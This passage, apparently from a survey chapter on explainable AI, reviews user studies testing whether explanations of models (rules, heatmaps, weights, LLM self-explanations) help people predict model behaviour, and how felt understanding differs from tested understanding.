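Asking people which rule they prefer can give a different result from timing them. In the paper's crowdsourcing experiments, 390 people gave nearly 3,000 judgements on rules about traffic accidents, quality of life in cities, films and mushrooms. When comparing a shorter rule with a longer one, they did not generally prefer the shorter one, and in two of the four subjects they slightly preferred the longer one. Longer rules take more time to read, as the experiments with aliens found, but some people seem to find them more convincing.

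#### Learning a rule from a machine

Muggleton and colleagues wanted to know whether a machine could teach people something they would not have worked out alone. In 1988, the AI researcher Donald Michie set this as a goal for machine learning. His "ultra-strong" criterion requires a system to teach people what it has learned well enough that they outperform people who only studied the data.

The experiment, in 2016, involved 43 cognitive science students who knew the logic programming language Prolog. They had to work out which reactions in an invented chemistry were "exothermic". The underlying rule had the same structure as the definition of a grandparent, but the chemical setting disguised this. A program called Metagol had learned the rule from examples. One group of 22 students first studied the examples and tried to find the rule themselves. Only one succeeded, and the researchers excluded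 that student from the results. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases, then read Metagol's rules and averaged 5.24 on a second, equivalent test.

A second group of 21 students used the rules without taking the first test. They averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from the first group's final score, so practice cannot explain the whole improvement. The starting score may exaggerate the gain, however. Guessing on the five true-or-false questions, out of seven in total, would earn an average of 2.5 points, but some students had probably left questions unanswered or said they did not know.

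This result is a gain, like a method's capacity and unlike a reading time. The average error fell from 5.24 to 1.76 out of 7, so Dhurandhar and colleagues' δ, the ratio of the later error to the earlier one, was about 0.34. The students also learned about a real model, since Metagol's rules were the model. A student who applied the rules correctly to new cases also correctly predicted what the model would do, so the same test measured understanding of both the explanation and the model.

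This would not have been true if the rules had been a surrogate for a neural network. The students could still have scored 5.24 for applying the rules correctly, but how well they predicted the network would also have depended on how often the rules agreed with it. The same applies to the formats Huysmans and colleagues compared. Unless a decision table lists everything a model does, its readers are predicting an approximation of the model.

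#### Applying a rule without knowing what it means

An earlier experiment by Muggleton and colleagues shows why the two kinds of understanding do not quite coincide, even for readable models. They gave 78 students four short Prolog programs that defined the relations grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor without using those words. The students answered seven questions about each program, such as whether the relation held between two particular people, and tried to give the relation a meaningful name. They could see each program again while answering the questions, so the scores measure how well they could use a program in front of them, but the definition of comprehensibility requires them to work from memory.

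| Relation | Students who named it correctly | Their average score | Students who named it wrongly | Their average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 46 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 23 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 18 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 39 | 3.08 |

The remaining students gave no name. Students who named a relation correctly also answered more questions correctly, but it is unclear whether recognising the relation made the questions easier or working through the questions helped them recognise it. Telling students to think of a name first did not improve their answers.

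Ancestor was the hardest program, with an average score of 4.2 across all students, compared with 6.2 for great-grandparent. It was probably difficult because its definition refers to itself (an ancestor is either a parent or the parent of an ancestor). Length does not explain the difference, since ancestor had four rules, while great-grandparent had eight in one version and three in another. All the students saw ancestor last, so tiredness may also have lowered their scores.

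The shorter version of great-grandparent used an additional relation, equivalent to "parent", to avoid listing every combination of mothers and fathers. Such shortcuts generally did not help. The best evidence for them came from this program, where the shortcut removed five of the eight rules, but the improvement was only marginally significant and appeared only under the most difficult conditions. Together with the delays that named concepts caused in the experiments with aliens, this suggests that a new concept has to replace a lot of text before it makes an explanation easier to use.

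Most students misnamed the grandfather program but still answered about five of the seven questions correctly. Some wrong names were close, such as "grandfather" for grandparent, so these students may have partly understood the relation. Others may have followed the rules step by step without recognizing what the rules described. Similarly, an employee could apply the bank's two-part rule correctly to every application without noticing that people with more debt must meet a higher standard.

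## Experiments on whether explanations help people predict a model

The bank's employees can predict its model by applying the two-part rule, but most explanations cover only part of a model, and some describe it incorrectly. A simulation test therefore checks readers' predictions against what the model does.

### How a simulation test works

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested six methods that produce heatmaps for image classifiers, with 1,150 crowd workers. Their procedure had five steps:

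1. They put each participant in one group. Six groups saw heatmaps, each from a different method. A baseline group saw none, and a control group saw heatmaps that marked eye-catching parts of the image and had nothing to do with the classifier.
2. In a learning phase, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers and, outside the baseline group, the heatmaps.
3. Participants predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images without any heatmaps, though they could look back at the earlier examples.
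4. They repeated the learning phase and the test twice with other images.
5. The researchers divided each group's accuracy by the accuracy of the baseline group.

Removing the heatmaps for the test keeps people from simply reading the model's decisions off them. If the bank's software put a green border around every approval letter and a red one around every refusal, readers who could see the borders would predict every decision without learning anything about income or debt. The control group shows whether people do better merely because they have something extra to look at. Separate groups are also important because if the same people took the test first without heatmaps and then with them, improvement from practice could be mistaken for a benefit of the heatmaps.

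People in the heatmap groups predict the classifier with explanations and those in the baseline group predict it without them, so the gain over the baseline is the nearest available measure of a method's capacity. It covers only the ability to predict, and only the cases in the test. Colin and colleagues express the gain as a ratio, so the bank's sentence about $5,000, which raised correct predictions from 4 to 6, would score 1.5.

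In another version of the test, people see one decision with its explanation and predict what the model would do if the input changed. For example, the bank could ask what the model would have decided if the refused applicant had owed $8,000. The explanation can stay in view because it concerns the original decision and is less likely to give the answer away. Most tests of language models use this version.

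### Simple models with visible workings

Many researchers expected people to understand a model better if it was simple and they could see how it worked. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 crowd workers. The model estimated New York apartment prices by adding up weighted inputs. One version used two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other used eight. Some participants saw the weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and others saw only the estimates. The two versions gave the same rounded estimate for almost every apartment, so the groups differed only in how the researchers presented the model.

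In the first experiment, participants trained on ten apartments and then guessed what the model would estimate for twelve new ones. People who saw the two weights guessed most accurately. People who saw all eight did worst, even compared with those who saw no weights, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. Both displays showed the whole model and so had perfect fidelity, but the two-weight display seems to have helped people predict the model, while the eight-weight display seems to have hindered them.

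The weights stayed on the screen during the guesses, so participants who had only two weights could calculate the model's estimate. A pilot for a later experiment provides better evidence of learning. Participants estimated each apartment's price before they saw the model's estimate. Those who had seen the two weights with earlier apartments came closer to the model's estimates than the others, probably because they remembered the weights.

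Being able to predict the model did not help people use it well. Participants who saw the two-input model's weights followed its estimates no more closely than those who saw the eight-input model without weights, although following the model would have made them more accurate. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model overpriced it because each bathroom added so much to the estimate. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who could not.

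The second experiment, with prices closer to the national median, gave the same results. In the third, participants estimated all the prices before they learned about the model, and seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting the error. In the fourth, seeing the weights again made people worse at correcting such errors, but the difference was no longer significant when they were warned about the unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights distracted people from the apartment. In the terms of Speith and colleagues, seeing the two weights made people better at predicting the model but could make them worse at assessing it, so a bank could not infer from a good simulation score that its staff would catch the model's mistakes.

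### Heatmaps for different images

Colin and colleagues used three pairs of categories. The classifier for huskies and wolves relied on the background, such as snow or grass. Another classifier separated the leaves of two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape. A third often confused red foxes with kit foxes. The table shows each method's score, where 1 means no improvement over the baseline. Bold marks statistically significant improvements.

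| Heatmap method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Unrelated heatmaps | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

GradCAM raised average accuracy on huskies and wolves from 62% to 82%, but no method helped with foxes. Saliency tied for last among the six methods on huskies and wolves but tied for first on leaves. Only SmoothGrad produced a significant improvement on both tasks.

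Colin and colleagues then looked for a measure that predicted these scores. A standard measure of fidelity did not, and methods that scored well on it may even have been slightly less useful. The heatmaps' compressed file size, a proxy for comprehensibility, predicted the scores better on huskies and wolves, where simpler heatmaps tended to be more useful. The results for leaves were inconclusive, and file size could not explain the failure on foxes.

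The best predictor was how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two categories. A heatmap shows which part of an image the classifier relied on, but not which feature of that part mattered. This hardly matters for huskies and wolves, because the highlighted background is visibly snow. But a person who learns that the classifier relied on a fox's ears still doesn't know which ear shape it associates with kit foxes. This account is tentative because it rests on only three pairs of categories. If it is right, someone could read a fox heatmap perfectly and still be unable to predict the classifier, and presenting the heatmap more clearly would not help.

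### Explanations that harm learners

Explanations can also leave people worse off than no explanation. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, extended Muggleton and colleagues' earlier work on teaching people machine-learned rules, and defined the effect of an explanation as

effect = accuracy after studying examples with the explanation − accuracy after studying examples alone.

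A negative result means that the explanation did harm.

The experiment used noughts and crosses, disguised as a contest for islands and resources so that participants could not rely on experience. Three earlier trials with the ordinary game had shown no consistent effect. A program learned rules for positions that a player could win in one, two or three moves. The main analysis covered 58 crowd workers, half of whom saw the rules explained in words and pictures.

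The explanations helped people with positions that take two moves to win. The rule for these positions was to make a move that leaves you with two "pairs" and your opponent with none. A pair is two of the three cells needed to win, with the third still free. The explanations made no significant difference to one-move wins, and people who saw the explanation for three-move wins got worse at them.

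To explain this, Ai and colleagues propose a *cognitive window*, in which a rule helps only if it is short enough to learn and takes less mental effort to apply than solving the problem directly. The one-move rule saves no effort, since a player can just look for the winning cell. The three-move rule had seven clauses, and they estimated that the crowd workers could learn only about two. They based this estimate on strategies that participants in the same study described, so the window fits these results but still needs to be tested on new ones.

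The experiment measured skill at the game, which matches the ability to predict the program only if the program's strategy is correct. It still shows that a complete and accurate explanation can have a negative effect, much like displaying eight weights. A follow-up, *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), found that teaching concepts in order of increasing complexity helped people learn, so the order of explanations matters as well as their content.

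### Language models that explain their own answers

A language model can explain its answer in fluent prose that is usually easy to read. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked whether such explanations let people predict the model's answers to related questions. For example, if a model answers that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly", a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too.

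They collected explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and had language models write related questions. Crowd workers then judged which answer, if any, each explanation implied. *Precision* is the share of implied answers that matched the model's real ones. On general-knowledge questions, it was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, where guessing would give 50%. In one failure, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich was hard to get in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork, but also answered that pork belly was not hard to find there. On a second task, predicting which of two replies people prefer, precision was 85% to 93%, but GPT-4 replaced people in judging which answers the explanations implied.

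Precision had almost no correlation (about 0.01) with how plausible people found an explanation. Disagreement among the raters cannot account for this, because their plausibility ratings correlated at 0.39 with one another. Training a model to give explanations that people like may therefore do little to make it more predictable.

However, Chen and colleagues did not measure how well people predicted the answers without explanations, so precision does not show a gain. They also left out questions for which an explanation implied no answer, about 40% of the general-knowledge questions. The bank's sentence about $5,000 could have perfect precision if readers declined to guess about applicants with little debt. In this respect, precision is closer to soundness than to the capacity of the method.

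#### People and language models as predictors

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing baseline by asking 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to altered questions, first without and then with its explanation of the original answer. They followed a two-phase design that Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal had used in 2020. Accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference small enough to be chance, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

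Language models gained far more than people did on the same kind of test. Explanations from GPT-4 and two other models raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points on average and a stronger model's by about 15. Part of the gap between language models and people may come from the procedure, since the language models first decided whether they could infer an answer, while people always had to guess. On questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help both people and language models, but their results only weakly support this for people.

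The volunteers' written reasons suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the altered question, and misled when they were persuasive but irrelevant. For example, one participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly thought it showed what GPT-4 would say about police officers.

#### Newer models

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models answered questions about short profiles, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained their answers. Five language models, four of which were also among the 18, then predicted the answers for real profiles that differed in one or two respects. No people took part. Mayne and colleagues report the share of possible improvement that the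 explanations achieved:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The normalised gain is the share of prediction errors that explanations removed. It equals 1 − δ, where δ is Dhurandhar and colleagues' ratio of errors when the task is to predict the model. Explanations raised the accuracy of predictions about GPT-5.2 from 72.5% to 82.1%, a normalised gain of 35%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% for the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, to 37% for Gemma 3 4B. It could not have reached 100%, because some models don't always give the same answer to the same question.

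Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its explanation was that it would not actively intervene, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and by even less for the other families. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that other models could supply. This information still counts towards capacity, since it helps readers predict the model, but only the remaining benefit is evidence that a model's explanations contain information specific to that model.

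#### Fluency and information

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared different kinds of explanation on the same test. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of answers GPT-5 mini predicted exactly.

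| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Influential sentence and words together | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Feature attribution rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| The most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

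The stiff template that quoted an influential sentence worked much better than the fluent rewriting. An evaluator grading them for ease of reading might well have preferred the rewriting. The comparison is not conclusive for human readers, because a language model has little trouble with awkward prose. The rewriting also had to be one concise sentence, so it may have lost information.

Much of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning came from the information it contained about the passage. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when GPT-5 mini predicted Llama, and still added an average of 18.2 points when GPT-5 mini predicted the other two models.

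### Why scores do not transfer easily

A model's explanations of itself can improve predictions of its behaviour in one field and worsen them in another. In Mayne and colleagues' tests, the average normalised gain was 43% for questions about diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B's explanations had a gain of 34% overall but −30% on moral dilemmas, where they made predictions worse.

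The choice of test questions also matters, because explanations can't improve predictions much when people already predict well. Without explanations, Hong and Roth's volunteers predicted 82% of GPT-4's answers when the altered question changed a word like "all" to "some", but only 36% when it reversed an assumption.

Methods that work on artificial problems may fail on ordinary ones. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) examined unexpected behaviour that language models showed in response to realistic prompts. For instance, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. None of them predicted better with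 any of three tools that describe a model's internal activity than with the conversation alone.

All three tools had helped in earlier tests, in which researchers had trained a model to have a hidden quirk. In the new test, the tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Karvonen and colleagues found that one tool's descriptions explicitly stated cause and effect in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered. They also cite Hase and Potts, who found that a method gained 35 percentage points on questions with planted hints and 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

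How much explanations help also depends on the reader. In Mayne and colleagues' tests, explanations raised accuracy by about 11 or 12 percentage points for the three weaker predictors and by only about 5 for the two stronger ones, which were already more accurate without explanations. But the ranking of models by how much their explanations helped was similar across the five predictors, with a coefficient of agreement of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranking may therefore hold for new readers more reliably than the size of the gain does, at least when those readers are also language models.

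## Studies that test understanding of the explanation and of the model in the same people

Most of the experiments described so far tested either how well people could use an explanation or how well they could predict a model. When researchers take two measurements from the same people, they can see whether one kind of understanding comes without the other. The applicant who reads the bank's sentence about $5,000 could fall into any of three gaps:

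- **Felt and tested understanding.** The applicant feels sure of how the bank decides, then fails a test on it.
- **Understanding the explanation and understanding the model.** The applicant grasps the sentence perfectly but concludes from it that debt doesn't matter.
- **Knowing one decision and knowing the whole model.** The applicant knows why their own application failed but not how the bank treats anyone else.

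The last two overlap, but people can also misunderstand a model after reading an explanation of all of it.

### What people read into an explanation

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied the gap between explanation and model. They showed 200 British crowd workers explanations of models that predict a patient's risk of a chronic disease from seven measurements, such as glucose level and body mass index (BMI). The models were simple and the explanations accurate, so low fidelity could not have caused any mistakes. Each participant saw four types of explanation, each for a different disease and patient:

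- *model architecture*, the structure of the whole model
- *feature importance*, a chart of how much the model relies on each measurement overall
- a *counterfactual*, the smallest change in two measurements that would reverse the prediction
- a *decision surface*, a map of how one patient's prediction changes with two measurements while the other five stay the same.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained enough information to judge the first statement but not the second, so the right answer for the second was "cannot infer".

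One decision surface, for example, was a map with glucose and BMI as its axes. A typical first statement was that raising the patient's glucose to 150 and BMI to 40 would change the prediction from low risk to high risk. Participants could check this by finding the point on the map, and 85% judged such statements correctly. The second statement was that BMI and glucose were the most influential of the seven measurements for this patient. Participants couldn't tell whether this was true from the map, because it shows nothing about the other five measurements. Only about 24% recognised this, fewer than the 33% expected from guessing at random among the three answers.

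| Explanation | Correct when the explanation settled the statement | Correct when it left the statement open |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures follow from the study's regression coefficients. For all four types, participants did significantly worse on statements the explanation left open.

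Participants rated the decision surface easiest to understand, followed by feature importance, the counterfactual and, far behind, the model architecture. The two types they found easiest were also the two they understood best and over-interpreted most. Xuan and colleagues conclude that easy explanations are more misleading. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. On the open statements, only the counterfactual differed significantly from the other types. Participants also over-interpreted the model architecture, which they found hardest, about as often as the easy explanations.

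The counterfactual may also have scored better because it confused some participants. They could have answered "cannot infer" because they were lost, and the researchers would have marked them right. People with low confidence chose that answer slightly more often than average, 1.95 times in eight questions compared with 1.88, but the difference was not significant. Participants did about equally badly on the open statements however well they had done on the others, so the people who understood the explanations best were not the ones who over-interpreted them most.

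A participant who answers an open statement wrongly may still hold a true belief about the model. BMI and glucose might really have been the most influential measurements, and the participant's mistake was to think that the map showed this. The experiment therefore shows that people who read an explanation correctly often form unsupported beliefs about the model, but not how often those beliefs would lead to wrong predictions.

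The study also provides some evidence that how well people feel they understand can differ from how well they do on a test. When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement true or false, participants who answered correctly were more confident than those who answered incorrectly. When it didn't, those who answered incorrectly were more confident, and the difference was clear for feature importance and model architecture.

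### Ratings and predictions

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared people's opinions of explanations with their success at predicting a model's outputs. They recruited 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and some took part twice, for a total of 39 simulation tests. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Students predicted a model's outputs first without explanations and then with them. They also rated from 1 to 7 whether each explanation showed them why the system had reached its decision.

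Hase and Bansal compared LIME with four other methods. Anchor gives a condition under which the model nearly always makes the same decision, the prototype method shows a similar known case, and the decision boundary method lists edits that would reverse the decision. The composite method shows the explanations from LIME and these three methods together. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, followed by the average rating.

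| Method | Reviews: change | Reviews: rating | Income: change | Income: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | 4.78 | **11.3** | 5.36 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 3.86 | 5.0 | 4.99 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 4.45 | 1.7 | 4.20 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 3.85 | 5.3 | 4.61 |
| Composite | 3.8 | 4.47 | 0.3 | 5.10 |

Only the figure in bold is statistically significant. On the income data, LIME had both the highest rating and the largest gain, but the composite had the second-highest rating and almost no gain. On film reviews, LIME again had the highest rating, but its gain was only one point.

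Hase and Bansal also checked whether a student who rated an explanation highly was more likely to predict the next answer correctly, and found no evidence of this. On both datasets, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −3 and +5 percentage points, so a modest connection is still possible. The gains in the table also have margins of error of roughly 9 to 13 points. The study is good evidence against using ratings in place of a prediction test, but it cannot show that ratings are worthless.

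The study also bears on the gap between explanation and model, because students had to pass a screening test on their explanation method and the task. The researchers excluded two who scored poorly. The rest could presumably read the explanations, yet most methods did not clearly help them predict the model. For example, the model had classified a review that began "A bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor's explanation was the single word "bittersweet". Students then had to predict the model's answer to an altered review, in which "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and other words had changed too. Anchor's explanation is very easy to read, but it covers only reviews that contain the word, so it did not cover the altered one. The model's answer changed to negative, and across all the methods only 7 of 13 responses were correct.

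#### Explanations with no information

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) went further and wrote explanations that could not help. They call these *placebic*, after a 1978 psychology experiment in which people accepted empty reasons for small requests. Their 189 participants chose the ages at which people should start claiming US Social Security, the state pension, to receive the most money over their lifetimes. An online calculator supplied the right answers. Everyone practised on ten cases, seeing the best ages after each one, then took a test of ten more without help.

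A third of the participants received no explanations. Another third received placebic ones, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run." The last third received what Shymanski and colleagues call *actionable* explanations, which gave a reason people could apply to other cases. For the same person, the actionable explanation was that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments.

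| Group | Average test error per choice |
|---|---|
| No explanations | 2.87 years |
| Placebic explanations | 3.05 years |
| Actionable explanations | 2.52 years |

Participants with actionable explanations made significantly smaller errors than those with placebic ones. Their advantage over the group without explanations was not quite significant (*p* = 0.07), although they earned significantly larger bonuses, which depended on how close each choice was. Yet the two groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with the AI assistant, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

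The result depends on which opinion the researchers measured. Participants' satisfaction with the assistant, which included whether they had enjoyed it, was almost unrelated to their test errors (a correlation of −0.07). Their ratings of whether the explanations had given them useful insight were related to their errors (−0.32), but the study could not show either that the groups differed on these ratings or that they were equivalent. Participants had also seen their errors and bonuses before they answered, so they may have been judging the explanations by their own scores.

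This experiment mainly shows the gap between how well people feel they understand and how well they do when tested. It also nearly separates comprehensibility from capacity, since the placebic sentences are true, short and plain, but reading them improved nobody's choices. However, Shymanski and colleagues did not ask whether people understood the sentences. They also wrote the explanations themselves, so the experiment compares two ways of writing explanations, and an automated method might produce either kind.

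#### Confidence before and after a test

People may not notice how little they understand until they have to use what they know. Psychologists call this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. They first demonstrated it by asking people how well they understood everyday devices and then asking them to explain how the devices worked. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion in 40 people supervised by video and 107 crowd workers who worked alone.

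Participants studied a model that predicted a borrower's risk of default. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, with each cell coloured by its SHAP score. They could also load more requests, or invent their own and see the prediction. They then described in writing how the model worked, predicted its output for eight questions, and saw their results. After each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

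| Average rating after | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions only | (not asked) | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing a description | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On average, the supervised group answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. By the end, 63% of the supervised participants and 72% of the online ones rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations. The online group's final rating was also lower than its rating before seeing any explanations.

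Participants lowered their ratings after seeing how they had done, which is better evidence that they had overrated themselves than the low scores alone. A rating of 4 meant understanding which inputs mattered more than others, and someone could know that and still fail to predict a risk of 29%. The supervised group had already begun to lower their ratings when they had to write a description, on which they spent 10.9 minutes on average. The online group spent 6.7 minutes writing and hardly changed their ratings at that stage. Asking people how well they understood the model would therefore produce different answers depending on when they were asked.

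In Chromik and colleagues' experiment, the coloured table made people feel they understood more, but many later changed their minds. Nobody took the test without explanations, so the experiment cannot show how much people had learned from the table.

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, mentions an experiment that found the opposite mismatch. Explanations of a model's inner workings improved people's tested understanding but had no significant effect on how well they felt they understood. An evaluator who relied only on people's ratings of their own understanding would have wrongly concluded that the explanations didn't help.

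### From one decision to the whole model

Chromik and colleagues' participants had to work out how the whole model behaved from explanations of single decisions. Six of them thought aloud, and their comments suggest where they went wrong. They could follow the explanation of an individual loan request but struggled to tell whether it was typical. They paid more attention to unusual cases and remembered them as general rules. One such rule was that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, which overlooked the effect of other inputs such as gender. Some also assumed that if having two dependants changed the risk in one direction, having fewer would change it less, and called the AI illogical when it did not.

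This is the gap between understanding one decision and understanding the whole model, although the evidence comes from only six people. The researchers tested participants' predictions for new cases but did not separately test whether they had understood the individual explanations, so the researchers cannot say how many of the wrong predictions came from people who had read every cell correctly.

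Sivaprasad directly compared explanations of single decisions with explanations of whole models. The models were small decision trees that predicted heart disease, and 49 crowd workers each read five explanations. One listed the inputs with positive SHAP scores. Two were local explanations, which showed the patient's path through the tree, and two were global explanations, which gave every rule that led to a high-risk prediction and pointed out the one that applied to the patient. The local and global explanations each had an easier version and a harder version, which used a larger tree.

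After each explanation, participants rated whether they understood how the model would behave for another patient. They also marked the inputs they thought were important, and the researchers compared these with the inputs in the explanation.

| Explanation | Rating of understanding (0 to 1) | Inputs misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP list | 0.66 | 12% |
| Local, easy | 0.71 | 7% |
| Local, hard | 0.67 | 13% |
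| Global, easy | 0.72 | 19% |
| Global, hard | 0.74 | 30% |

Participants made the most mistakes about the harder global explanation, and errors differed significantly between explanations. They also gave it the highest rating, though the ratings did not differ significantly. This is another gap between felt and tested understanding, but this time the test covered the content of the explanation.

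The mistakes are harder to interpret. Participants had more chances to miss an input with a global explanation, where they had to mark every input in the tree, than with a local one, where they had to mark only those on a single path. The wording also misled them. Some explanations gave a high risk "even if" the patient was not a heavy smoker, and in the harder versions about half the participants or more left out the inputs introduced this way. That omission is reasonable in everyday English, because "even if" suggests that smoking made no difference.

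The ratings of the local explanations are more informative about the gap between understanding one decision and understanding the whole model. A local explanation contains one path through the tree, and another patient might follow a different one. Yet participants who read a local explanation rated their understanding of how the model would treat another patient about as highly as those who read all the high-risk rules. The bank's applicant would be making the same claim if they felt able to advise a friend with no debts after reading only the sentence about $5,000. But Sivaprasad did not ask anyone to predict the model's output for another patient, so the results only suggest that the participants' claim was false.

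### Whether better design would close the gaps

A designer could object that these studies used bad explanations. Shymanski and colleagues' results partly support this objection, because people made better choices when a plain sentence included a reason than when it did not. But the improvement came from added information, and a designer who looked only at satisfaction with the assistant would not have known to add it.

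Another way to add information is to combine explanations. Xuan, Small and colleagues suggested pairing types that each show what the other leaves out, such as a decision surface and a chart of feature importance, and *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) develops this idea. The results of simply showing more have been discouraging so far. Hase and Bansal's composite of four kinds of explanation did not clearly improve predictions.

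*Explanation Navigator*, by three of the researchers from the disease study, describes interviews with nine people that point to a possible reason. One explanation was a set of curves showing how a credit applicant's score would change with each input. All nine participants judged an input's importance from its curve, although the curves alone cannot establish importance. When the interviewers added a chart of feature importance and a counterfactual, participants did not reliably correct themselves. One participant saw that the importance chart happened to agree with their reading of the curves and took this as proof that the reading was sound.

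Letting people explore a model does not reliably help either. Participants in Chromik and colleagues' study could invent loan requests and watch the prediction change, but still answered fewer than three of eight questions correctly. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments, reports mixed findings on whether interactive explanations improve understanding. It also cites evidence that people new to AI benefit less from explanations than experts do and are more likely to be satisfied without good reason.

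Xuan and colleagues got better results by correcting the mistake directly. They drew on research on teaching, which has found that people give up a misconception more readily if someone tells them it is wrong, explains why, and supplies the right answer. Their chatbot checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it cannot, the chatbot explains why and shows one that can.

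The study tested this with 316 crowd workers in three groups. One group saw only the explanation and a short note about it, another had a chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits, and the third had the full version. Nobody could use a chatbot during the test. The explanation contained the answers to four of the ten test questions, and the right answer to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows the results for feature importance. The last row follows from the other two.

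| | Explanation only | Limits pointed out | Full chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Questions the explanation could answer | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Questions it could not answer | about 37% | about 50% | about 73% |

For the curves, overall accuracy rose similarly, from 40.1% to 49.2% and then 72.0%. The chatbots probably did not just teach people to answer "cannot tell" more often, because people also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer. A more serious concern is that some of the improvement may have come from extra practice. Both chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants, and they spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the group without a chatbot.

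The chatbot therefore seems to reduce how much people read into an explanation, which was the problem in the disease study. The test did not show whether the chatbot also helps them understand the model, because it did not ask anyone to predict the model's behavior from everything they had seen. Suppose the bank's applicant learned to answer "cannot tell" when asked whether debt matters. That would be better than believing it doesn't, and it might stop the applicant from giving a friend bad advice, but the applicant would still not know how the bank treats people with less debt.

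## Questionnaires, opinion surveys and reviews of evaluation practice

Tests of understanding take time to design and mark, so many evaluators ask people for their opinions instead. They show participants an explanation and ask how strongly they agree with each statement in a list. A bank could ask applicants to rate "The letter was easy to understand" or "I understand how the bank decides". The first statement is about the explanation and the second is about the model, but published questionnaires often mix the two.

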